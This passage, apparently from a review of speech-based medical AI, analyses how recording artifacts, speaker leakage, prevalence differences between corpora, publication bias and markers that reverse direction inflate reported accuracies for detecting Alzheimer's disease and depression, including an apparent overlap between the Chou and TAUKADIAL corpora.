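ADReSSo's creators balanced the groups by age and sex and removed steady noise, but *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) shows that the recordings still contain information about the diagnosis outside the speech. The team obtained the original recordings of the 158 training speakers from the organisers, extracted the stretches without speech, and trained a small network on two kinds of input, wav2vec 2.0 representations and MFCCs (a standard summary of how energy is spread across frequencies). The average AUC on non-speech audio was 0.66.

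The team traced this partly to bit rate, the amount of data an MP3 file uses per second. The bit rate was constant in 16 of the control recordings and variable in all the others, including every patient's. The two types of file have different noise floors (the level of noise that remains when nobody speaks).

Bit rate can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a model recognised the 16 constant-rate files perfectly and knew nothing else. It would rank those controls below every patient and tie on the other 61:

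$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{16}{77}\times 1 + \tfrac{61}{77}\times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.60$$

Even this is probably more than the models could get from the file type. The most reliable sign of the bit rate lay between 14 and 16 kHz, but the team had resampled all audio to 16 kHz, which preserves only frequencies below 8 kHz. The models must have used other traces of the file type, other differences between the recordings, or bits of speech that the software had mistaken for silence.

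The team also tested a Chilean corpus of 21 patients and 18 controls, where the average AUC on non-speech audio reached 0.75. Human annotators had marked where people spoke, so stray speech is an unlikely explanation. However, 16 of the patients' recordings had a sampling rate of 11,025 Hz, compared with only two of the controls'. Classifying the recordings by sampling rate alone would have given a balanced accuracy of about 83%. Ten controls' recordings also used a type of compression that appears in none of the patients' files. The team converted everything to the lowest sampling rate before training, but the clue remained, perhaps because files with different sampling rates also came from different devices.

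### Why noise removal is only a partial fix

None of the cleaning methods in this study consistently removed the clue from ADReSSo. Noise reduction raised the AUC of wav2vec 2.0 on non-speech audio. In the Chilean corpus, noise reduction alone didn't help, but evening out the loudness before reducing noise brought the AUC closer to 0.5.

Noise-removal software mainly targets background noise, so echo, the microphone's frequency response and traces of compression can remain. The software also has to estimate which part of the sound is noise, and it distorts the voice in ways that depend on the noise it removes. If patients' recordings originally had different noise from those of healthy speakers, the cleaned recordings will have different distortions, and a model can learn those instead of signs of the disorder. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech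 Detection* (2025) reports that differences unrelated to the disorder persist in a cleaned version of UA-Speech, a dysarthria corpus. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from recordings with different noises added on purpose.

Cleaning can also make a model worse at recognising the disease. Sun and colleagues applied five noise-removal methods to the original Pitt recordings, trained models on the results and tested them on the independent Lu corpus. Cleaning the training and test recordings with the same method worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but every version did worse than no cleaning. They also tried Kimi-Audio, a general-purpose audio and language model that they hadn't trained on Pitt. It recognised patients and controls about equally well in the original recordings, but in the noise-removed version of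 Pitt it mistook many more controls for patients, and its F1 score for controls fell from 0.66 to 0.45.

The good transfer from the original recordings is surprising. If their background noise nearly reveals the diagnosis, a model trained on them should do badly on Lu. The training method may explain why it didn't. Liu and colleagues retrained the whole network, while Sun and colleagues left theirs frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. Sun and colleagues' model did no better on the original Pitt recordings than on the cleaned ones, so it probably never learned to use the noise. But freezing a network doesn't always prevent it from using noise. In Amiri and Kodrasi's experiment, a frozen wav2vec 2.0 scored 98% with the added noises and 70% without them.

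TalkBank now distributes both versions of the corpus, the noise-removed one as "Pitt" and the other as "Pitt-orig". According to Sun and colleagues, many papers don't make clear which version they used. An accuracy of 95% on the original recordings may depend heavily on the recording conditions, so it isn't comparable with the same figure on the cleaned ones.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends two ways of dealing with corpora whose recording conditions vary. Researchers can use only transcripts and other manually annotated features, or they can replace the corpus with one recorded under strictly controlled conditions. Transcripts omit everything in the voice that words don't convey, and new recordings are expensive, but with either option researchers don't have to prove that a cleaning method worked. This is hard to prove because a model that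 fails when given only silence may still be relying on microphone differences, which can be much easier to detect when someone is speaking.

### The silence test on depression interviews

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a similar test on E-DAIC, the larger of the two American depression corpora, and on four corpora of dysarthria, Parkinson's disease and stuttering. They trained classifiers on the first second of each interview, on the silences, and on the full audio. In 84% of the interviews the first second contains no speech, and in the rest it often contains the experimenter's voice. The table gives the weighted F1 scores for the original recordings.

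| Input to the classifier | First second | Silence | Full audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 acoustic measurements | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 88 acoustic measurements | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| wav2vec 2.0 representations | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that the models may be using background noise or other features of the recordings. They add that their results don't identify the source of the clue or show that the clue accounts for all of the models' performance.

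Class imbalance is a simpler explanation for the depression results. Only 66 of the 275 speakers (24%) are depressed, so a model that labeled every speaker "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Three of the nine scores in the table equal that figure, and a fourth is 0.01 higher. After noise removal, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.72, and five of the nine were below 0.66.

The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are not much more impressive. The test set has about 55 people, of whom perhaps 13 are depressed. A model that found five of them and wrongly flagged five healthy people would score 0.75. With so few test speakers, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so even the best score is compatible with a model that has learned nothing. Silence and speech may score alike because the classifiers learned little from either. Balanced accuracy would help show whether they did, but Jouaiti and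 Ma report only weighted F1.

The scores for the first second and the full audio are also oddly close. They differ by at most 0.01, with or without noise removal, whereas in the other corpora they often differ by 0.10 or more. This would be expected if neither input carried any signal, but a mistake in preparing the audio could also cause it.

A strong link between room and diagnosis is less likely in E-DAIC than in Pitt, because E-DAIC groups speakers by questionnaire score, not by recruitment channel. Recording conditions may still differ between its official training and test sets. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reports severe differences and therefore merges all the interviews and divides the speakers at random. The new training and test sets have similar recording conditions, so the resulting score is a poor guide to how the model would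 do in a new clinic.

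## Why the starting score is often too high

A large drop between two scores can mean that the second is low or that the first was too high. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on DAIC-WOZ, the American corpus of depression interviews. The model labelled 98% of test segments correctly when its training data included other segments from the same people, but only 59% when the people were new to it. The language, microphone and speaking task did not change during this 39-point drop. If someone published the 98% and then tested the model in another country, most of the drop would come from testing on new people rather than from the change of country.

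### The same speakers in training and test data

Yeh and colleagues designed their experiment to vary only whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data. They removed the interviewer's speech and the silences from all 189 interviews, then joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment. They picked 38 people at random as test speakers and divided each person's segments in half. One set of halves, totaling 714 segments, was the test set for both training sets, which had 5,117 segments each. The first training set came entirely from the other 151 people. To make the second, the team replaced 714 of those segments with the test speakers' unused halves.

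They tried three designs: wav2vec 2.0 with a simple classifier on top, the multilingual XLS-R combined with 88 acoustic measurements, and a version of wav2vec 2.0 that uses all of the network's layers instead of only the last. They also trained an adversarial version of each, with a second classifier that predicts who is speaking. Training adjusts the layers that both classifiers share so that the second one fails. Ideally, this removes information about the speaker's identity without removing information about depression. The table shows the percentage of test segments each model classified correctly.

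| Model | Pre-trained network | New speakers | Shared speakers | New speakers, adversarial | Shared speakers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | frozen | 54.1 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 75.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | fine-tuned | 58.7 | 97.7 | 62.4 | 94.8 |
| XLS-R and acoustic measurements | frozen | 57.3 | 62.3 | 59.4 | 67.1 |
| XLS-R and acoustic measurements | fine-tuned | 58.7 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
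| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | frozen | 64.5 | 76.3 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | fine-tuned | 70.3 | 98.3 | 66.6 | 96.5 |

The fine-tuned adversarial XLS-R model scored 54.8% in both conditions, and its reported F1 score exactly matches that of a model that gives every segment the same label. So 54.8% is probably the score of a model that has learned nothing, and most of the results for new speakers are only slightly better. With 38 test speakers, those results could easily be off by ten points or more, but that isn't enough to explain the gaps of 28 and 39 points in the fine-tuned wav2vec models.

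Adversarial training didn't remove the effect. The fine-tuned last-layer model identified the speaker of 91% of test segments when the same speakers appeared in its training data, compared with 2.6% by chance. The adversarial version still identified 67%, and its depression accuracy fell by only three points. On new speakers, adversarial training helped some models and hurt others. Because so much information about identity remained, the experiment can't show how well a model would perform without it. XLS-R comes closest to that case, since it identified the speaker of at most 10% of segments. Sharing speakers between the training and test data raised its accuracy by no more than about eight points.

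"Speaker" leakage may be too narrow a name. Each participant gave one interview, so segments from the same person also share a room, a microphone position and a conversation, and the model may have relied on any of these. Yeh and colleagues present the shared-speaker condition as a stand-in for repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic already has recordings of the patient. But a person's label never changes in DAIC-WOZ, whereas a real patient might have recovered since the last recording, and a model that had memorised the old label would then be wrong.

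Leakage can also make the model itself worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, trained models to predict PHQ-8 scores from single utterances and held out a fifth of the DAIC-WOZ participants for a final test. They split the remaining data into training and validation sets, either by participant or by utterance. For the audio model, splitting by utterance cut the average validation error from 4.98 to 3.60 points but raised the final test error from 5.00 to 5.37. Training stopped when the validation error stopped improving. When the two sets shared speakers, the validation error kept falling as the model memorised those speakers, so training ran longer and the model overfitted.

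Predicting the average training score for everyone would have produced an error of 5.15 on the final test. The audio model trained without leakage was barely better than that, and the one trained with leakage was worse. Leakage had less effect on a text model, whose validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51, probably because a few sentences identify a person less reliably than a voice does.

Even a very simple classifier scores higher when it can be tested on people it was trained on. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues used one that gives each recording the majority label of the five most similar training recordings. Their data came from Bridge2AI, a collection from specialty clinics in North America, and everyone read the same passage aloud. The team trained on first halves of recordings and tested on second halves. Balanced accuracy was 55% when the halves came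 from different people and 64% when they could come from the same people. Using the same passage and averaging the sound over each half left relatively little to recognise a person by, so the effect could well be larger in free conversation.

### How many studies have this problem

Sha and colleagues also re-examined 25 depression studies from an earlier systematic review, which they chose because it had filtered for better-quality work. Twenty of the 25 used DAIC-WOZ. The team concluded that 12 had leakage or were at high risk of it. They reported that the training and evaluation data overlapped in eight of these. The evidence for the other four is weaker. In two, the training and validation curves matched suspiciously well, and in a third the team thought it likely that segments from one recording had ended up in different sets. They included the fourth because the paper "focuses on identifying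 speakers", which isn't evidence of leakage.

Danylenko and Unold reviewed 66 papers that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. They found leakage in six and couldn't rule it out in another 16, because those papers describe their data preparation too vaguely.

Leakage doesn't appear to be the main reason for high scores in this literature. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the sensitivities and specificities that Sha and colleagues list, averages 78.5% in the 12 studies flagged for leakage and 77.8% in the other 13. Leakage does seem to contribute to the highest scores, since five of the six studies with a balanced accuracy of 88% or more are flagged. But some flagged studies score close to chance, and many unflagged ones score well. Either the unflagged studies have unnoticed leakage, something else inflates their scores, or some of them do detect depression. One possible source of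 inflation is the interviewer's questions, which were fed to the model in 28 of Danylenko and Unold's 66 papers.

Ordinary quality checks can miss leakage. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, a meta-analysis of 105 studies, rates 94% of them at low risk of bias in the speech test itself, using criteria such as whether they clearly describe the model and speech features. Sha and colleagues point out that such frameworks come from traditional statistics and often overlook faults specific to machine learning.

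### Pooled corpora with different shares of patients

Pooling corpora can inflate a score even when no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. If half the speakers in an Italian corpus are depressed but only a tenth in a Mandarin corpus are, a model can get a fairly good score by assigning a higher risk to anyone who speaks Italian.

*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (October 2026) provides a way to calculate how good. Imagine a predictor that never hears any speech. It knows only which corpus each person comes from, and it gives everyone in corpus $k$ the same risk score, the prevalence $p_k$. If that corpus has $P_k$ depressed and $N_k$ healthy speakers, with totals $P$ and $N$ over all corpora, the predictor's AUC is

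$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corpus}} = \frac{\sum_{p_j>p_k} P_jN_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{p_j=p_k} P_jN_k}{PN}$$

The denominator counts every pair of one depressed and one healthy person. The first sum counts the pairs that the predictor ranks correctly because the depressed person comes from the corpus with the higher prevalence. The second counts ties, mostly pairs from the same corpus, at half a point each. The team applied the formula to five corpora with 590 speakers, two of which are the young and elderly groups of MPDD, a Mandarin collection.

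| Corpus | Language | Depressed | Healthy | Prevalence | Correctly ranked pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Androids, reading | Italian | 58 | 54 | 52% | 58 × 386 = 22,388 | 3,132 |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 41 | 100 | 29% | 41 × 286 = 11,726 | 4,100 |
| EATD | Mandarin | 30 | 132 | 19% | 30 × 154 = 4,620 | 3,960 |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 11 | 76 | 13% | 11 × 78 = 858 | 836 |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 10 | 78 | 11% | 0 | 780 |
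| Total | | 150 | 440 | 25% | 39,592 | 12,808 |

In the first row, for example, each of the 58 depressed Italians outranks all 386 healthy people in the other four corpora. There are 150 × 440 = 66,000 pairs in total, so

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corpus}} = \frac{39{,}592 + 6{,}404}{66{,}000} = 0.697$$

The result would be 0.5 if all corpora had the same prevalence, and 1 if one corpus contained only patients and the other only controls.

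A real model can take this shortcut only if it can tell the corpora apart, which turned out to be easy. The team tested features from five self-supervised speech models and the set of 88 acoustic measurements. With any one of these six feature sets, a simple classifier identified the correct corpus for at least 97.5% of speakers, compared with 27.5% for always guessing the largest corpus.

The team then trained depression classifiers on the same six inputs. When the corpora were pooled and each was split by speaker between training and test data, AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. Five of the six were below the 0.697 of the predictor that uses no audio. When one corpus at a time was held out for testing, AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. XLS-R had both the highest pooled score (0.725) and the lowest held-out score (0.434), so choosing a model by its pooled score would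 have meant choosing the one that transferred worst.

Two further tests examined whether unequal prevalence causes this gap. One shuffled the depression labels within each corpus, which destroys any link between speech and depression but keeps each corpus's prevalence. If the pooled score still exceeds the held-out score, the excess must come from something other than depression. After shuffling, the gap was 0.003 for the three Mandarin corpora (corpus-only AUC 0.567), 0.023 with DAIC-WOZ added (corpus-only AUC 0.621), and 0.060 with all five corpora.

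In the other test, the team removed speakers until every corpus had a prevalence of about 19%. The gap between pooled and held-out AUC fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for the speech model WavLM-Base, and from 0.113 to −0.032 for the acoustic measurements. Removing about as many speakers without changing the prevalences barely changed the gap, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop.

Both tests suggest that prevalence matters, but they give different estimates of how much. For the self-supervised models, the gap that remained after shuffling was less than a third of the original, whereas equalising prevalence removed nearly all of the original gap for WavLM-Base. The second result is imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.12 for the remaining gap. The team reports only differences for that test, so it's unclear whether the pooled score fell or the held-out score rose.

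The team warns against subtracting 0.697 from a model's AUC to estimate its "real" ability, because the model may rely only partly on the shortcut and also detect some depression. The pooled and held-out tests also weighted the training examples differently, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the shortcut alone. English and Italian are each represented by a single corpus, so the effect of language can't be separated from that of the corpus. The two MPDD groups have only 21 depressed speakers in total. Giving some speakers more weight instead of removing others roughly halved the gap for the acoustic measurements but hardly changed it for WavLM-Base, so it isn't a dependable fix.

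### Why smaller studies report higher accuracy

A model usually improves with more training data, so larger studies should report higher accuracy. In dementia research they report lower accuracy. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021), in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality*, first showed this for 51 speech classifiers. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, extended the analysis to 59 classifiers, drawn from three reviews that cover 77 studies. One of these is the review by Petti and colleagues, with its average accuracy of 89% for Alzheimer's disease. The trend they found was

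$$\text{accuracy} = 1.02 - 0.04\log n - 0.09\,c$$

where $n$ is the number of participants, and $c$ is 0 for Alzheimer's disease and 1 for other cognitive impairment. Assuming a natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, expected accuracy for Alzheimer's disease falls from about 86% in a study of 50 people to 77% in a study of 500.

Berisha and colleagues give two reasons. One is luck combined with selective publication. Suppose ten teams each test a model whose true accuracy is 75%, and only the best result is published. Even if every team does everything right, the published figure will average about 89% if each team tests 20 people, and about 80% if each tests 200.

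Scores from small test sets vary in the same way in real data. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports an accuracy of 61% for detecting depression in the brain scans of 1,868 people. When the team drew samples of 20 people from the same data, some models reached 95%. A large dataset didn't protect against such errors unless the test set was also large, so a study with 1,000 participants that tests on only 20 of them still has an unreliable score.

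The other reason is overfitting to the test data. A researcher may look through thousands of acoustic measurements, keep the 20 that best separate all patients from all controls, and only then split the people into training and test sets. Because the test speakers helped to choose the measurements, they no longer provide an independent test. Trying many models on the same test set and keeping the best has a similar effect. Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues simulated this kind of search for Alzheimer's classifiers (*Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*, 2016) and found that it could plausibly account for an appreciable part, often more than half, of the apparent improvement.

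The lower accuracy of larger studies may also partly reflect a harder task. These studies may recruit at more clinics, include milder cases or use more varied equipment. The regression accounts only for the type of impairment, so it can't rule this out.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to recover the true accuracy from the published figures. They assume that a team with $n$ participants observes

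$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon_n$$

The first two terms are the true learning curve, which rises towards a limit $A$ because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative. The third term is the average gain from overfitting, and $\varepsilon_n$ is chance variation, whose spread also shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$. Readers see $y_n$ only if it exceeds a publication threshold. The team estimates all these quantities together, and in simulations the method recovered the true curve well.

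Many published accuracies for speech-based detection of Alzheimer's disease lay above the confidence band of the corrected curve. The correction is difficult to check because there are few large studies for comparison, and the available ones use brain scans. For Alzheimer's disease, the estimated limit of 88% fits the 91% that a later study achieved with 85,721 scans. For autism, the estimated limit was 87%, with an interval from 80% to 93%, but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that a better model might close this gap, but the correction may also have removed too little of the inflation.

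In the version published in 2025, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha add the limitation that they assume overfitting fades as samples grow. This isn't true when a speech model relies on a shortcut such as background noise, so recruiting ten times as many people under the same conditions won't make the score more accurate.

### Hundreds of attempts on 189 interviews

Depression research is especially prone to these problems because so many teams use the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Danylenko and Unold assessed 66 papers, and 46 of them report results only for the validation set, which is often the same 35 people the team used to choose between versions of its model.

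Scores also vary by chance with the random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the model's starting values and, in some studies, who goes into the test set. The accuracy of Sha and colleagues' simple classifier ranged from 50% to 76% across 50 seeds, so a team that ran it once could have reported any of those results. Only one of the 25 studies that Sha and colleagues re-examined used several seeds, and 54 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold reviewed rely on a single run.

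Other teams can rarely check the results. Of the 66 papers, ten provide code and only five describe their data, model and training in enough detail to repeat the work. Even in those five, the errors range from 3.66 to 5.51 points on the PHQ-8 scale. The largest is worse than the 5.15 points that Danylenko and Unold got by giving every speaker in their own test set the same score, though the test sets differ.

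Sha and colleagues also tested depression detection without these faults. They kept the speakers in the training and test sets separate and averaged results over 50 random seeds. They trained three standard classifiers on eleven acoustic measurements from Bridge2AI, a dataset in which about 13% of participants had a questionnaire score in the depressed range. Balanced accuracy was between 50% and 54%, where 50% is chance. A neural network that followed the sound over time also scored 50%.

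Depression may still be audible in speech despite this result. The participants read a set passage, the team used no self-supervised speech models or transcripts, and the clinics had recruited many people for voice or neurological disorders, which also change how someone speaks. Yeh and colleagues' best model reached 70% on new speakers. If a realistic starting score for depression from sound alone is between 50% and 70%, a model that gets 52% in a new clinic has lost at most 18 points, whereas comparing it with a published 95% would suggest a loss of 43.

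## Markers that reverse direction between corpora

A model whose accuracy was measured soundly on its original corpus can still rank people backwards in a new one. This happens when a marker that is higher in patients in the training corpus is lower in patients elsewhere. Suppose a model learns from picture descriptions that patients are silent for more of the recording than controls. If patients in the next corpus are silent for less of it, the model gives controls higher risk scores than patients. Adjusting for prevalence can't correct this, because the relation between speech and diagnosis has changed.

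### The arithmetic of a reversal

Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference between two groups as the mean of the patients minus the mean of the controls, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Assume that a marker follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and pick one patient and one control at random. The difference between their values has a mean of $d\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, because the variances add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

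$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An effect of +0.5 gives an AUC of 0.64, and an effect of −0.5 gives 0.36. The reversed score is as informative as the original, and a clinic could simply turn it around, but it would need a few labelled local patients to find out that it should.

When a model combines markers, a marker that reverses lowers performance more than one that becomes uninformative. For example, a model that adds two independent markers, each with an effect size of 0.5, has an AUC of 0.69. If one marker becomes uninformative in a new corpus, the AUC falls to 0.60. If that marker reverses instead, it cancels the other one, which still works, and the AUC falls to 0.50.

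Some reversals have an obvious cause. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* compares how 25 people with MCI and 25 matched controls retold a story from memory. The controls talked for longer, whereas the impaired group had talked for longer in the same team's earlier work on the Cookie Theft picture. Someone who has forgotten a story has little to retell, but can keep describing a picture that stays in view. Pauses were longer in the impaired group in both tasks, so a model based on pause length would have transferred, while one based on total duration would have failed. Cohen and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant effect of speaking task on pauses and speech rate, but with 13 studies it had little power to detect one.

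### Seventy markers in four corpora

*Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* looks for reversals systematically. The team calculated 70 markers of timing, loudness, vocabulary, word class, repetition and coherence for NCMMSC, Pitt, TAUKADIAL and Chou, a Mandarin corpus from Taipei. They merged Alzheimer's disease and MCI into a single "cognitive risk" group and calculated $d_m^{(c)}$, the effect of marker $m$ in corpus $c$. A marker has a direction conflict if

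$$\min_c d_m^{(c)} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_c d_m^{(c)} > 0$$

A marker conflicts if it is higher in patients in at least one corpus and lower in at least one other. By this definition, 59 of the 70 markers conflict, as do 20 of the 24 that the team had selected as its core set.

Pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") made up a larger share of patients' speech in all four corpora. The ratio of content words to function words was lower in all four, which is nearly the same finding. This fits with trouble finding words, since a speaker who can't think of "stool" can still say "it". The team names one other consistent marker, timestamp coverage, which measures how well the transcript lines up with the audio and may reflect the transcription more than the patient.

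Timing markers were much less stable. Patients had a lower share of silence in NCMMSC and a higher share in the other three corpora. Their speech rate, measured in characters, was higher in NCMMSC and Pitt and lower in TAUKADIAL and Chou. The team also lists average pause length and long pauses per minute among the markers that depend heavily on the corpus.

The Pitt result for speech rate is odd, because Cohen and colleagues found that people with Alzheimer's disease speak about 0.66 standard deviations more slowly. Differences in measurement could explain this. The measured rate can change depending on how quiet a stretch must be for the software to count it as silence, where the software marks the end of an utterance, and whether it divides by speaking time or total time.

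In NCMMSC, the mix of tasks may explain the reversal. If controls contributed relatively more word fluency recordings, which contain long silences, they would seem to pause more than patients. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Exploiting Pre-Trained ASR Models for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition Through Spontaneous Speech*, that 47 of the 79 Alzheimer's recordings came from one person. If the audit averaged over recordings rather than speakers, that person's habits could have set the direction of several markers.

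### How many conflicts chance would produce

The definition ignores the size of an effect and its margin of error, so a marker with effects of +0.01 and −0.01 counts as a conflict. If none of the 70 markers were related to cognitive decline and each sign were a coin flip, all four signs would agree with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$, so about 61 markers would conflict. TAUKADIAL and Chou share speakers, which makes their signs agree more often and lowers the expected number to about 57, compared with the 59 the team found.

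The count therefore can't be used to distinguish strong markers that reverse from weak markers whose signs are random. Both make it hard to carry a rule from one corpus to the next, but they call for different responses. A weak marker adds a little noise and can safely be left out of a model, while a strong marker that reverses will cause serious errors in the model's predictions.

A marker can also reverse direction between corpora by chance, even if its true effect is the same in all of them. Cohen and colleagues estimate the effect for speech rate in MCI at only 0.27 standard deviations. In a corpus with 47 patients and 40 controls, like Chou, an effect of that size would appear with the wrong sign about one time in ten. Across four corpora of the sizes used here, the signs would conflict about one time in five.

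The markers that showed no conflict in direction between corpora need the same caution. Four of the 24 core markers had no conflict, and four or five would be expected if the directions were random. The case for pronouns rests mainly on their plausible link to word finding, not on this count.

The team also compared "task families" and found that 29 of the 70 markers reverse between picture description and connected speech. This does not measure the effect of the task, because the connected-speech corpus is TAUKADIAL, and Luz and colleagues, who created it, describe all its recordings as picture descriptions.

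Ikeuchi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about timing markers. They trained a separate model on each of five corpora in four languages. Each model had some useful timing markers, and average pause length was among the 20 most important features in four of the five models. However, each model could learn its own direction for a marker, so a marker could be useful in all five corpora and still reverse between them. Timing markers have transferred between English and Spanish, though, so reversal isn't inevitable.

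### The same Taiwanese speakers in two corpora

The team then ran a leave-one-corpus-out test, training a simple classifier on three corpora at a time and testing it on the remaining one. They did this with transcript embeddings from XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and with wav2vec 2.0 representations of the audio. The table gives the AUC on each held-out corpus, including results for GroupDRO, a training method meant to improve performance on the corpus where the model does worst. The XLM-R score for TAUKADIAL is inferred from the reported average.

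| Held-out corpus | XLM-R | XLM-R with GroupDRO | wav2vec 2.0, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.462 |
| Pitt | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.502 |
| TAUKADIAL | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Chou | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.688 |

An AUC of 0.968 for detecting MCI would be exceptionally high in a corpus the model was not trained on. When Ikeuchi and colleagues trained and tested acoustic models within the Chou corpus, the models reached an AUC of only 0.67. Luz and colleagues' baseline had a balanced accuracy of about 60% on TAUKADIAL's Chinese test speakers.

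The most likely explanation is that the test speakers were in the training data, since Ikeuchi and colleagues identify Chou as the Mandarin half of TAUKADIAL. The descriptions of the two corpora support this. Both come from Cardinal Tien Hospital in Taipei and have 261 Mandarin recordings. TalkBank's *DementiaBank Mandarin Chou Corpus* describes three pictures, of a father with a baby, a night market and a park, and Luz and colleagues report that the Chinese speakers in TAUKADIAL described three pictures of Taiwanese culture.

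The team calls its third corpus "TAUKADIAL Mandarin", but its 507 recordings from 169 speakers match the whole bilingual corpus, so it seems to contain all 87 Chou speakers and 82 Americans. The team added the corpus name to each speaker's ID, so a person in two corpora would have had two IDs, and a check for duplicates would have missed them. The control experiment with shuffled training labels couldn't have revealed the overlap either, because a model that memorised those labels would have learned the wrong diagnoses.

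The labels are a further test of this explanation. *Segment-Level Mandarin Chinese Speech-Based Cognitive Impairment Detection via an Autoencoder* (Shao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts Chou and the Chinese part of TAUKADIAL as two of its four independent datasets. It lists 258 recordings in each, with 140 from people with MCI in Chou and 131 in TAUKADIAL. The nine-recording difference would be three people whose diagnosis differs between the two releases. This matches the speaker counts, since TalkBank lists 47 people with MCI in Chou, while Ikeuchi and colleagues list 44.

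Now imagine a model that has memorised the TAUKADIAL diagnoses and has no other ability. Tested on Chou, it ranks 44 of the 47 patients above all controls and can't tell the other three from controls:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{44}{47} + \frac{3}{47}\times\frac{1}{2} = 0.968$$

In the opposite direction, the model has memorised the Chou diagnoses and guesses for the Americans, who fall in the middle of the ranking. TAUKADIAL has 95 patients, 51 of them American, and 74 controls, 31 of them American. Three of the Taiwanese controls rank among the patients because Chou labels them as patients. Counting the correctly ranked pairs, with half a point for ties, gives

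$$\text{AUC} = \frac{40\times 95 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3\times 44) + 31\times 44 + \tfrac{1}{2}(31\times 51)}{95\times 74} = 0.856$$

The actual scores were 0.968 and 0.849, or 0.969 and 0.857 with GroupDRO. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the result depends on where three people fall in the ranking, and real models don't memorise perfectly. But memorisation alone is enough to explain both high scores. The wav2vec 2.0 results also support this explanation, because that model performs at chance on NCMMSC and Pitt but almost perfectly on Chou.

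Only the NCMMSC and Pitt results are therefore informative about new speakers. XLM-R's average over these two is 0.63, not 0.77.

### Why NCMMSC is harder than Pitt

The model did fairly well on English speakers in Pitt, but its score of 0.739 isn't evidence of transfer from Mandarin to English. The training data looks purely Mandarin but almost certainly included TAUKADIAL's 82 Americans. Luz and colleagues report that one of the three pictures these Americans described was the Cookie Theft drawing, which Pitt also uses, so both the language and the picture were familiar. The model failed on Mandarin speakers in NCMMSC although it had trained on other Mandarin speakers, but the two results together don't show that a shared language counts for little.

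NCMMSC's language was in the training data, but two of its three tasks, word fluency and free conversation, were not. What a text model learns from patients' picture descriptions may be of little use when someone is listing animals. The contrast with Pitt suggests that the task matters, but NCMMSC also differs from the training corpora in other ways. Some of its patients have Alzheimer's disease and others have MCI, and most of its speakers have regional accents or use dialects.

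Poor transcripts are another possible cause. Qin and colleagues tried two speech recognisers on NCMMSC, with character error rates of 68% and 80%. A text classifier that sorted recordings into Alzheimer's disease, MCI and healthy was 75% accurate with manual transcripts, but only 54% and 50% accurate with the automatic ones. Always answering "healthy" would have been 40% accurate. A newer recogniser would probably do better, but *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* doesn't name the source of its NCMMSC transcripts.

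Models that Qin and colleagues trained on NCMMSC audio put about 80% of recordings from new speakers in the correct group out of three. Some of that accuracy may come from shortcuts, but this result makes it unlikely that these patients sound and talk like healthy people.

### Attempts to protect the weakest corpus

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on one corpus if it does well on the others. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error on the worst corpus instead:

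$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the model's loss on training corpus $g$ and $\theta$ its parameters. In each round of training, the method multiplies each corpus's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$ and rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight to the corpora with the highest loss, which pushes training to reduce the loss on them. The team ran 100 rounds with $\eta = 0.1$.

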